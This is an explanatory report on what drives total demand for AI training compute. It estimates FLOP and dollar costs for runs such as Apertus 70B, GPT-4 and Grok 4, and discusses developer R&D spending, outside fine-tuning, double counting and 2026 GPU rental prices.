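# What drives total demand for AI training compute, and how fine-tuning changes it

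## What is training compute?

Training compute is the arithmetic that computers perform to build an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. Large models need so many that the counts are written in scientific notation, where 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. The chips that do this work are expensive and often scarce.

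Total training compute consists of developers' R&D compute and the compute everyone else uses for fine-tuning. Developers are the larger organisations in the field, and they train their own large models from scratch. Their R&D compute covers experiments, generating synthetic training data, models that are never released to the public, and the final training runs for released models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model somewhat further for one's own purpose. Cheaper fine-tuning could raise total training compute by bringing in new users, or lower it by letting organisations skip training from scratch.

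### The life of one model

Apertus 70B is a language model from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Few models of its size have such a complete public record. Like other language models, it is a very large mathematical function, and it has 70 billion adjustable numbers called parameters. Its inputs and outputs are tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones.

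In the first stage, pre-training, the model received stretches of text and assigned a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusted each parameter slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes pre-training on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, using 2,048 to 4,096 chips at a time for several months. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

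Post-training, the developer's own further training of its base model, came next. The team trained the model on about 4.2 million examples of requests with good answers. It then collected several answers to each of about 450,000 prompts, scored them, and trained the model towards the higher-scoring answers. Pre-training and post-training together make up the final training run.

The team released Apertus in September 2025. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference, which also uses compute but is not training because it does not change the parameters. Apertus is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the parameters and fine-tune them, for instance on legal documents or a regional dialect. When a developer fine-tunes its own model, this counts as post-training.

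In October 2026 the project released a successor. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports that the team resumed pre-training from the 2025 parameters instead of starting again, using about 2 trillion more tokens that now included images and audio. The new post-training added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

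### Counting the operations

A simple rule gives the compute for most language models:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which processes the token, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. *Estimation*, the method page for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, sets out this derivation. The rule itself goes back to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020.

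For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70e9 × 15e12 = 6.3e24 FLOP

That is the size of Apertus 70B, for which Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted the operations layer by layer. They got 6.74e24, about 7% more than the rule gives. Much of what the rule leaves out is attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, but the difference is small at ordinary lengths. In the last stage of Apertus 1.5's pre-training, which used texts of up to 262,144 tokens, the throughput that Xu and colleagues measured implies about 1.4 trillion FLOP per token, compared with 420 billion under the rule. But that stage covered only about 50 billion tokens.

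Using the wrong parameter count causes a bigger error. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network, so the rule needs their active parameters rather than the total. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. With the active parameters, the rule gives 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

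The same arithmetic gives rough estimates for the other stages. Even if every one of Apertus's 4.2 million instruction examples had filled the 4,096-token limit, one pass over them would have taken about 7e21 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the pre-training compute. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, leaves fine-tuning out of its compute estimates because it was such a small fraction of the total. Leaving it out is riskier for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, since the model has to generate many attempts before any parameter changes. Inference needs only the forward pass, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 140 billion FLOP per token. It would have to process about 45 trillion tokens before its inference compute matched its pre-training compute.

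Most leading developers no longer publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders estimate compute from the hardware, as number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation (the share of peak speed that the job achieves). When the hardware is also uncertain, they may infer compute from test scores. Epoch AI considers its most solid estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 either way, and its most speculative ones to within a factor of about 30. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the most speculative group because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

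### From operations to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak speed is in FLOP per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the industry still uses as a benchmark, has a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second in the number format developers commonly use for training. At 30% utilisation, it performs about 1.07e18 FLOP in an hour. If an hour costs $2, a dollar buys about 5.3e17 FLOP. The example run of 6.3e24 FLOP then takes 5.9 million chip-hours and costs about $12 million.

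By the same calculation, an outsider would need about $80 of compute to fine-tune all 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, if the job ran as efficiently as a large one.

Thirty per cent utilisation is a fair assumption. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report about 6 million chip-hours for the main run of Apertus 70B, on chips with the same nominal peak performance as the H100, which implies utilisation of about 32%. That figure for chip-hours excludes failures, downtime and early performance problems. They estimate that a realistic repeat would occupy 4,096 chips for 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost nearly $18 million, and effective utilisation would be about 21%.

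The $2 price looks low at the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At $2.74, the example costs about $16 million. Denain and Wu allow for pre-training utilisation of 15–35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00, which put the same run between $8 million and $35 million. A dollar figure for a training run is therefore hard to interpret without the price and utilisation it assumes.

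### What "training cost" can mean

The $12 million is what it would cost to rent the chips for a final training run at market rates. Reports also use "training cost" for at least three other quantities, and the quantities differ by much more than the uncertainty in any one of them.

Amortised cost is the usual measure for developers that own their chips. It charges the run with the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, plus energy. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assume that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve in price-performance, the computing power that one dollar of hardware buys. Under that assumption, hardware is worth about 28% less after a year. Their formula for a run is approximately:

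amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value in the linear form used for short periods. If each chip is worth $40,000 at the start, an illustrative figure that includes its share of the servers and network, the example run's 673 chip-years have an amortised cost of about $8.7 million before energy. Across the models studied, costs based on cloud rental prices were on average about twice as high as amortised costs.

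Cost can also mean the purchase price of the whole cluster. At the same assumed $40,000 per chip, a cluster of 4,096 chips costs $164 million, and it can train other models afterwards. For GPT-4, which OpenAI published in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $40 million and a purchase price of $800 million. Either figure can reasonably be called the cost of GPT-4, but the amortised cost is the better guide to the economics of a single model, and the purchase price is the better guide to how much capital a newcomer would have to raise.

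The widest measure of training compute is all the compute a developer uses for R&D in a year, of which final training runs are only a minority. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024. This figure can rise even when the final training run shrinks. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise to $9 billion in 2025. The yearly figure matters more for total demand because experiments occupy chips just as final runs do.

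### Who buys compute, and why developers want more

Some developers own their chips. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Analysts use this unit, the H100-equivalent, to add up chips of different makes and generations. At 30% utilisation, a site that size could in principle do the arithmetic of the 6.3e24 example in about four hours.

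Other developers rent their chips. SemiAnalysis describes AI labs signing four- or five-year contracts for clusters of tens of thousands of chips, and smaller labs signing contracts of one to three years. A big cloud company will often sign the contract with a smaller provider and resell the capacity to a lab. The same chips can then appear in three companies' accounts, so adding up announced deals overstates demand. Apertus is an exception to both patterns, since its team received a grant of chip-hours on a public supercomputer.

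Fine-tuners are the most numerous buyers, but each one buys the least compute. A job like the $80 one above needs a few chips for a short time, and a user can rent them on demand.

Developers want ever more training compute mostly because of scaling laws. By training many models of different sizes, researchers found that a model's error at predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as parameters and training tokens increase. A common form is error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and A and B are constants fitted to the experiments. The exponents come from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla. Because they are small, large reductions in error take far more compute. If a developer divides its compute between N and D in the best way, ten times as much compute removes about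 30% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about 90 times as much. The best division in those experiments was around 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often go far beyond that (Apertus 70B had 214) because a smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run afterwards.

A developer that can afford ten times the compute can therefore predict fairly well how much the error will fall before it spends the money, which is unusual in research. However, the curves apply to prediction error and don't directly measure how useful a model will be or what customers will pay for it. Developers have so far considered the risk worth taking. The compute used to train frontier language models, the most compute-intensive or capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

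## How is total demand calculated?

The total for a year starts with the number of developers and what they spend on compute. Multiplying by the share of spending that goes into R&D, and then by the number of operations a dollar buys, turns that spending into training compute. The fine-tuning that everyone else does comes on top:

total training compute = (developers × average compute spending × R&D share × FLOP per dollar) + outside fine-tuning

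No organisation publishes all these numbers, so an estimate has to combine company disclosures, press reports and data on chip sales.

### What each term measures

The first term is the number of developers, and there is no natural cut-off for which ones to count. Epoch AI tracks compute use at five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Leaving out the rest has little effect on the total if they use little compute.

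Average compute spending is a developer's yearly bill for all computing, including inference. For companies that rent their chips, the cloud bill is a good measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and that Anthropic spent just over 40% of that. Spending is harder to measure for Google and Meta, because their chips also run advertising and content recommendations, and about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business. For these companies, it is easier to start from the capacity their AI labs use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes assigning chips to whoever uses them, so chips that Anthropic rents from Google count only towards Anthropic.

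The R&D share is the fraction of the compute bill that pays for R&D rather than inference. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, which makes its R&D share about 60%. The share has to refer to the same bill as the spending figure. For instance, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI's cloud bill presumably excludes that inference. Including it might raise OpenAI's total compute by about 25%, which would lower an R&D share of 60% to 48% even though the amount of R&D compute stayed the same.

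The earlier figure of 5.3e17 FLOP per dollar assumes an H100 at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour. That utilisation is high for research. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

The compute demand from outside fine-tuning is the number of jobs times the compute used per job. The best data would be the records of the cloud companies and fine-tuning services that run the jobs.

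### An illustrative total for 2025

Suppose that five developers each spent $10 billion on compute in 2025 and put 60% of it into R&D:

5 × $10 billion × 60% × 5.3e17 FLOP per dollar ≈ 1.6e28 FLOP

This is about 2,500 times the compute of the 6.3e24 example run. The calculation uses round numbers for illustration, but some of the inputs can be compared with evidence.

The $10 billion average looks about right. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that the labs at Google and Meta together had roughly 15% of a world total of about 16 million. The five developers therefore had at most about 6.4 million, an average of 1.3 million each, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI alone. If the others paid as much as OpenAI for each unit of year-end capacity, the average bill was no more than about $12 billion.

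OpenAI's bill and chip capacity also support the price of $2 an hour. Its capacity grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If growth was steadily exponential, capacity averaged about 900,000, or 7.9 billion chip-hours over the year. Dividing the $16 billion bill by those hours gives $2.03. Epoch AI worked out the capacity from the electrical power of OpenAI's data centres, not from the bill, so the calculation isn't circular.

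Utilisation is the least certain input. If utilisation across all R&D were 15% instead of 30%, the total would halve to 8e27 FLOP, because the $30 billion would have bought the same number of chip-hours but the chips would have done half as much arithmetic.

The total so far excludes outside fine-tuning. The $80 job described earlier takes 4.2e19 FLOP, so a million such jobs would add 4.2e25 FLOP, or about 0.3% of the total. Adding 1% would take nearly four million jobs.

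### Counting a base model only once

That last term is small only if it counts just the extra training. Suppose ten organisations each fine-tune the 6.3e24 FLOP example model with a 4.2e19 FLOP job. The base model and the ten jobs together used about 6.3004e24 FLOP. If a database included the base model's compute in each fine-tuned model's entry, its eleven entries would add up to 6.9e25 FLOP, about eleven times the compute actually used.

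The cumulative figure shows how much compute went into a particular model's abilities. A yearly total should include only the operations that chips performed that year, so Denain and Wu count a base model's compute once, even when its developer also released a fine-tuned version. Likewise, for a successor such as Apertus 1.5, only the resumed training adds to the total.

Double counting can also happen between the two parts of the formula. A developer's post-training is already part of its R&D compute. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the job runs on chips included in the developer's bill, so an analyst has to decide which part of the formula to count it in.

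### How the terms grow

When quantities multiply, so do their growth factors. If the number of developers and the R&D share stay fixed while spending triples each year and price-performance improves 1.49-fold, training compute grows by

3 × 1.49 ≈ 4.5 times a year

Growth rates of 200% and 49% multiply to give total growth of about 4.5 times (3 × 1.49), whereas adding the percentages would wrongly give 3.5 times. Changes in the other terms also multiply. If the R&D share fell from 60% to 50% over the year, growth would be 4.5 × 50/60, or about 3.7 times. Outside fine-tuning is added rather than multiplied, but it is now too small to affect the result much.

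OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's has been growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At Anthropic's rate, the product would be about 6.

The 1.49 comes from Epoch AI's estimate of how much peak performance per dollar improved each year across all AI chips sold from early 2023 to the end of 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 1.36 to 1.66, which puts growth in compute between 4.1 and 5.0 times a year. The estimate is adjusted for inflation but spending figures usually aren't, so the factor to use with them is 1.45, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties. The uneven pace of improvement is a bigger problem. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.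 If spending tripled each year throughout, compute would have grown about 3.2 times a year in the first period and 6 times a year in the second.

Two other sets of trends fit the multiplication well. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in their training compute. For the industry as a whole, capital spending at the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is 2.5, which is also the yearly growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. The leading developers' compute has therefore grown much faster than the supply of new chips, which can continue only as long as they can take over chips from other users.

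### Why the average misleads

Multiplying average demand per organisation by the number of organisations gives the correct total if both figures cover the same organisations. The total can be wrong if the count is updated but the average is not.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu report $141 million for MiniMax in the year to September 2025 and $216 million for Z.ai in the year to June 2025, though the Z.ai figure excludes hardware the company owns. The average is about $180 million, compared with $6 billion for a developer in the illustrative case. The table compares adding one more $6 billion developer with adding fifty small ones. Its last row uses even smaller organisations spending $18 million each, about what a realistic repeat of the main Apertus 70B run would cost.

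| Case | Developers | Total R&D compute spending | Average per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative 2025 case | 5 | $30.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| One more top-five developer | 6 | $36.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Fifty more like MiniMax and Z.ai | 55 | $38.9 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Fifty more at $18 million each | 55 | $30.9 billion | $0.6 billion |

Adding one large company to the original five raises the total by 20%. Adding fifty companies like MiniMax and Z.ai raises it by 30%, about as much as adding one company the size of OpenAI, whose R&D compute spending was projected at $9 billion for 2025. The original five would add the same amount in under three months if they tripled their spending every year. Adding fifty organisations the size of Apertus would raise the total by only 3%.

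Multiplying 55 developers by the old average of $6 billion would give $330 billion, more than eight times the true figure in the third row. Using the typical small developer's $180 million instead would give about $10 billion, a quarter of the true figure.

The R&D share has a similar problem. Suppose one developer spends $16 billion, half of it on R&D, and nine others spend $200 million each, 90% of it on R&D. The simple average of their shares is 86%, which would make total R&D spending $15.3 billion. The true figure is $9.6 billion, because the developer with the low share does most of the spending. The average has to be weighted by spending. With only a handful of large developers, it is safer to calculate R&D spending for each one separately and add the results.

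### The terms affect one another

In a real market, the terms of the formula affect one another. Suppose a sixth developer arrives with $10 billion to spend in a year when the supply of chips is fixed. With the other terms held fixed, the formula gives 20% more compute. But if the six had to share the chips that the five were using, their bidding would raise the price from $2.00 to $2.40 an hour. FLOP per dollar would fall by a sixth, and the total would still be 1.6e28.

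That is the extreme case. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a new developer could outbid other kinds of users, and training compute would rise somewhat. The incumbents might also spend more to keep up, or cut back if the newcomer took their customers or investors.

A company can spend much more on compute without adding to the world's total. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. The agreement added no chips to the world's supply, and xAI lost the use of the ones it rented out. Raising Anthropic's spending in the formula without lowering xAI's compute would count the same chips twice.

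### Demand is not the same as purchases

Demand is the amount of compute that buyers would use at a given price. Bills and chip sales record purchases, which also depend on how much suppliers can deliver. Purchases understate demand when chips are scarce, and can overstate it when developers have signed long contracts for more compute than they turn out to need. The illustrative 1.6e28 is therefore an estimate of compute bought and used in 2025, and demand at $2 an hour may have been higher.

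Rental prices help to separate demand from supply. In 2026 prices rose and so did the amount of compute buyers got, so demand must have grown faster than supply could at the old prices. If prices had risen because supply shrank, buyers would have ended up with less compute. By May the price of a GPU-hour (an hour's use of one AI chip) had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes. SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU. The largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) judged that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

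These prices cover all uses of the chips, so they do not cleanly measure demand for training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Much of the pressure on prices may therefore have come from inference, but developers still have to pay the higher price to train a model.

Prices climbed further over the summer and have been volatile since. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the trading platform Ornn put the H100's rental price at $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month. The transaction index mentioned earlier was $2.74 in mid-October. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites data from the company Silicon Data showing that the spot price (for immediate rental) of the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, was 28% higher in November than in May. One-year contract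 prices rose 22% and two-year prices 14%. Prices for longer contracts may have risen less because renters expected the shortage to ease.

In late November it showed signs of easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented. Parekh's *AI* (2026) lists SpaceX cutting its rents, Anthropic handing back chips, and new restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips, which freed capacity for others.

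The price indexes had not fallen much by early December. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, cites Ornn as saying that the on-demand market dipped only once, slightly, when the remote-access ban took effect. Ornn's price for a B200 rose 40% in three months, from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour, while SemiAnalysis' index rose 20%, from $5.52 to $6.62. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but both measures are hard to reconcile with a general glut. The late-November reports fit better with a surplus among particular sellers.

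Because rental prices rose, part of the growth in spending during 2026 bought no extra computation. At $2.74 an hour, a dollar spent on H100s buys 3.9e17 FLOP instead of 5.3e17, and the $30 billion of R&D spending in the illustrative case would buy 1.2e28 FLOP instead of 1.6e28. Developers with older fixed-price contracts avoid the increase until they renew.

Spending and use have also diverged among developers' customers, but in the opposite direction. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged in 2026 while chip rents rose. Customers used far more AI, but their spending on it slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-payments company Ramp, said that spending was slowing fastest at the companies that used AI most. A developer facing both price changes pays more per hour of compute and earns less per token,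 which makes it harder to fund further growth in training from revenue.

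## What does a frontier training run cost?

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the most expensive training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI puts its cost at $490 million, about twelve times the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Both figures cover only the final training run. Newer models have probably cost more, but their developers publish too little for outsiders to say how much.

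### The first systematic estimates

Few concrete estimates of training costs were public before 2024. From Epoch AI's database of notable models, Cottier and colleagues selected those released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. The first version of their study covered up to 45 models, according to the summary by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, and the revised version covers 41. They looked up the type and number of chips and the length of each training run, and combined these with 142 historical hardware prices.

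Their preferred method gives the amortised cost, counting servers and networking equipment as well as chips. A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the cloud rental price at the time. The team usually used the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes from cloud companies showed that customers can negotiate prices well below the list price. For four models, they also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and staff.

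Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself, had no purchase price because Google had never sold them. The team averaged an estimate of the manufacturing cost with the price of a comparable Nvidia chip and arrived at about $5,000 per TPU. This helps explain why the estimated cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, $30 million, was lower than GPT-4's, although Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra took more than twice as much compute.

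Amortised costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Costs based on rental prices and on the clusters' purchase price both grew 2.5-fold a year, so the growth rate hardly depends on the method. The estimates for individual models are much less certain. The amortised cost could be wrong by a factor of three or four for a model trained on GPUs, and by a factor of five for one trained on TPUs.

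On average, the AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of a final run. The rest of the servers accounted for 29%, the network connecting them for 17%, and energy for 9%.

Over the whole development of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, hardware made up 47–64% of the cost, research and engineering staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. Counting all of development raises GPT-4's hardware cost to $90 million. The number of contributors grew from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4, but staff's portion of the cost barely changed because hardware costs grew just as much. The staff figures are rough because they depend on a guess about how much of their time contributors spent on each model, with a median of 20% for every model except Gemini Ultra. Excluding pay in company shares lowers staff's portion to 19–33%.

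### One run, several prices

Two developers had published enough for Cottier and colleagues to check their two methods of estimating cost. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method only $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a language model from an open research collaboration, the final run's share of the project's grant was about $1.2 million. The amortised estimate for BLOOM was $0.8 million and the rental estimate was $2.0 million. Neither method was consistently closer, and the amortised estimate was too low both times.

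The differences are much larger in absolute terms for a recent model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours on Colossus, xAI's first data centre in Memphis. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) puts the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip. The table shows five ways to price the Grok 4 run. The first row applies the amortisation formula from the 2024 study to that hardware cost, and the fourth uses the H100 transaction price from mid-October 2026.

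| Way of pricing Grok 4's final run | Cost |
|---|---|
| Amortised, with chips losing 28% of their value in a year, plus energy | about $350 million |
| Amortised, with Epoch AI's assumptions for Grok 4 | $490 million |
| Rented at about $2 an hour, as Epoch AI assumes | $490 million |
| Rented at $2.74 an hour | about $670 million |
| Purchase of all the hardware in Colossus | $7 billion |

Epoch AI's rental and amortised estimates agree exactly, whereas in the 2024 study rental costs were on average about twice the amortised costs. The first row suggests that the agreement is partly due to the choice of hardware price and depreciation rate. The purchase price is 14 times the rental cost because the 200,000 chips could supply 246 million chip-hours in 51 days, after which xAI could use them for something else.

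### How fast the cost is growing

In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold yearly growth since 2020. The match is less exact than it looks, because the 1.49 covers only the years since 2023. A separate Epoch AI estimate, based on a longer hardware record, puts the improvement in price-performance at 1.35-fold a year, which implies compute growth of 4.7-fold. Both results fall inside Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for compute growth, which is 4- to 6-fold a year. On either estimate, most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of it on a logarithmic scale.

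The growth rate of 3.5 is much higher than the 2.4 from the 2024 study. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites both rates and describes each as growth in the amortised hardware and energy cost of final runs. If so, the type of cost doesn't explain the gap. The two trends also cover different models and different periods, one starting in 2016 and the other in 2020.

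Some of the largest training runs of the late 2010s produced game-playing systems, and the 2024 study includes one of them, DeepMind's AlphaZero. An expensive model near the start of the period raises that end of the trend line and makes later growth look slower. Epoch AI found this effect in its data on training compute, where two related systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, alone distorted the whole trend.

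The estimated TPU prices also lower the 2024 study's growth rate. Without the models that depend on those prices, the rate rises to 3.0, which closes more than half the gap, and its confidence interval (2.4 to 3.7) includes 3.5. The two explanations overlap because AlphaZero ran on TPUs.

The choice of growth rate makes a large difference after a few years. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, growth of 2.4-fold a year leads to about $1.1 billion by December 2026, and growth of 3.5-fold to about $4.4 billion. No publicly recorded run comes near either figure. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds only a tenfold rise since GPT-4 after inflation. Costs rose about 2.9-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, and no more expensive run has been recorded since. Developers' growing secrecy could explain much of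 this apparent lack of growth.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A developer can put more compute into a training run by using more chips, using faster chips or training for longer. Epoch AI measured all three for frontier models released since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Together these imply that compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one factor. Utilisation improved by about 10% a year among the 22 models with estimates, so it contributed little.

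The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year and training time grew 1.53-fold, so chip-hours grew about 2.6-fold a year. That is close to the 2.5-fold annual growth in cost at rental prices in the 2024 study, although the periods are not identical. A chip-hour therefore cost roughly the same from year to year, while the arithmetic it could deliver grew by about 40% a year.

Buyers of whole clusters paid more for each chip over time. Pilz and colleagues studied the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year, so the cost per chip rose by almost 20% annually, much less than the performance per chip. With more and better chips, the performance of these machines grew 2.5-fold a year, or 2.7-fold for those that companies owned. Training compute grew even faster, partly because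 training runs got longer.

That cannot continue indefinitely. Suppose a developer has chosen a release date and needs to decide when to start training. A run of L years is limited to the hardware and algorithms available at its start. If these improve together at a continuous rate of g per year, the result of the run is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

A longer run performs more computation but starts with older technology. The product of these two effects is highest when L = 1/g, where L is the run's length in years and g is the continuous annual rate of progress in algorithms and hardware combined. Epoch AI estimates that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold. This gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40 and a best length of about 8.6 months. A 12-month run would achieve about 6% less, and an 18-month run about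 30% less. The best length could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months, mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

The training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace it would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth may slow before then, because many runs already take more than 100 days and developers in a fast-moving field want to release new models often. Epoch AI therefore expects training time to grow by only 10–20% a year through 2030.

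If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. The amortised cost would be about the same, since it depends on chip-hours, but the cluster's purchase price and power demand would both have to grow 1.4 times as fast.

### Estimates for named models

The table gives estimates for some of the best-known models. The compute figures come from Epoch AI, except for GPT-4.5's, which comes from the hardware calculation below. The costs for Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Opus 4 are calculated from their compute, assuming 30% utilisation and $2 an hour.

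| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of final run | Type of cost figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | $40 million | Amortised |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | $30 million | Amortised |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6e25 | A few tens of millions | Statement by Anthropic's chief executive |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | about $70 million | Rental, from compute |
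| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2e26 | about $390 million | Rental, from hardware |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | about $280 million | Rental, from compute |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5e26 | $490 million | Rental and amortised |

Llama's compute is the most reliable figure in the table, because Meta published the number of parameters and tokens. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI started from the likely compute of an earlier Claude model and assumed that Anthropic had scaled it up. Epoch's range of 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP corresponds to a cost of about $90 million to $380 million.

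Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and an outside estimate to conclude that OpenAI had between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for the GPT-4.5 run. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that each H100 cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. This fits with the roughly $500 million that Denain and Wu attribute to all of OpenAI's final runs for 2024, which was about a tenth of its R&D compute spending.

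At 30% utilisation, 185 million chip-hours would perform about 2e26 FLOP. Epoch AI had also inferred GPT-4.5's compute from its test scores and got 6.4e25 FLOP, less than a third as much. That is lower than even the 9e25 FLOP implied by the smallest cluster and shortest run in the hardware estimate. The hardware evidence is more direct, but the gap shows how uncertain compute figures for closed models can be.

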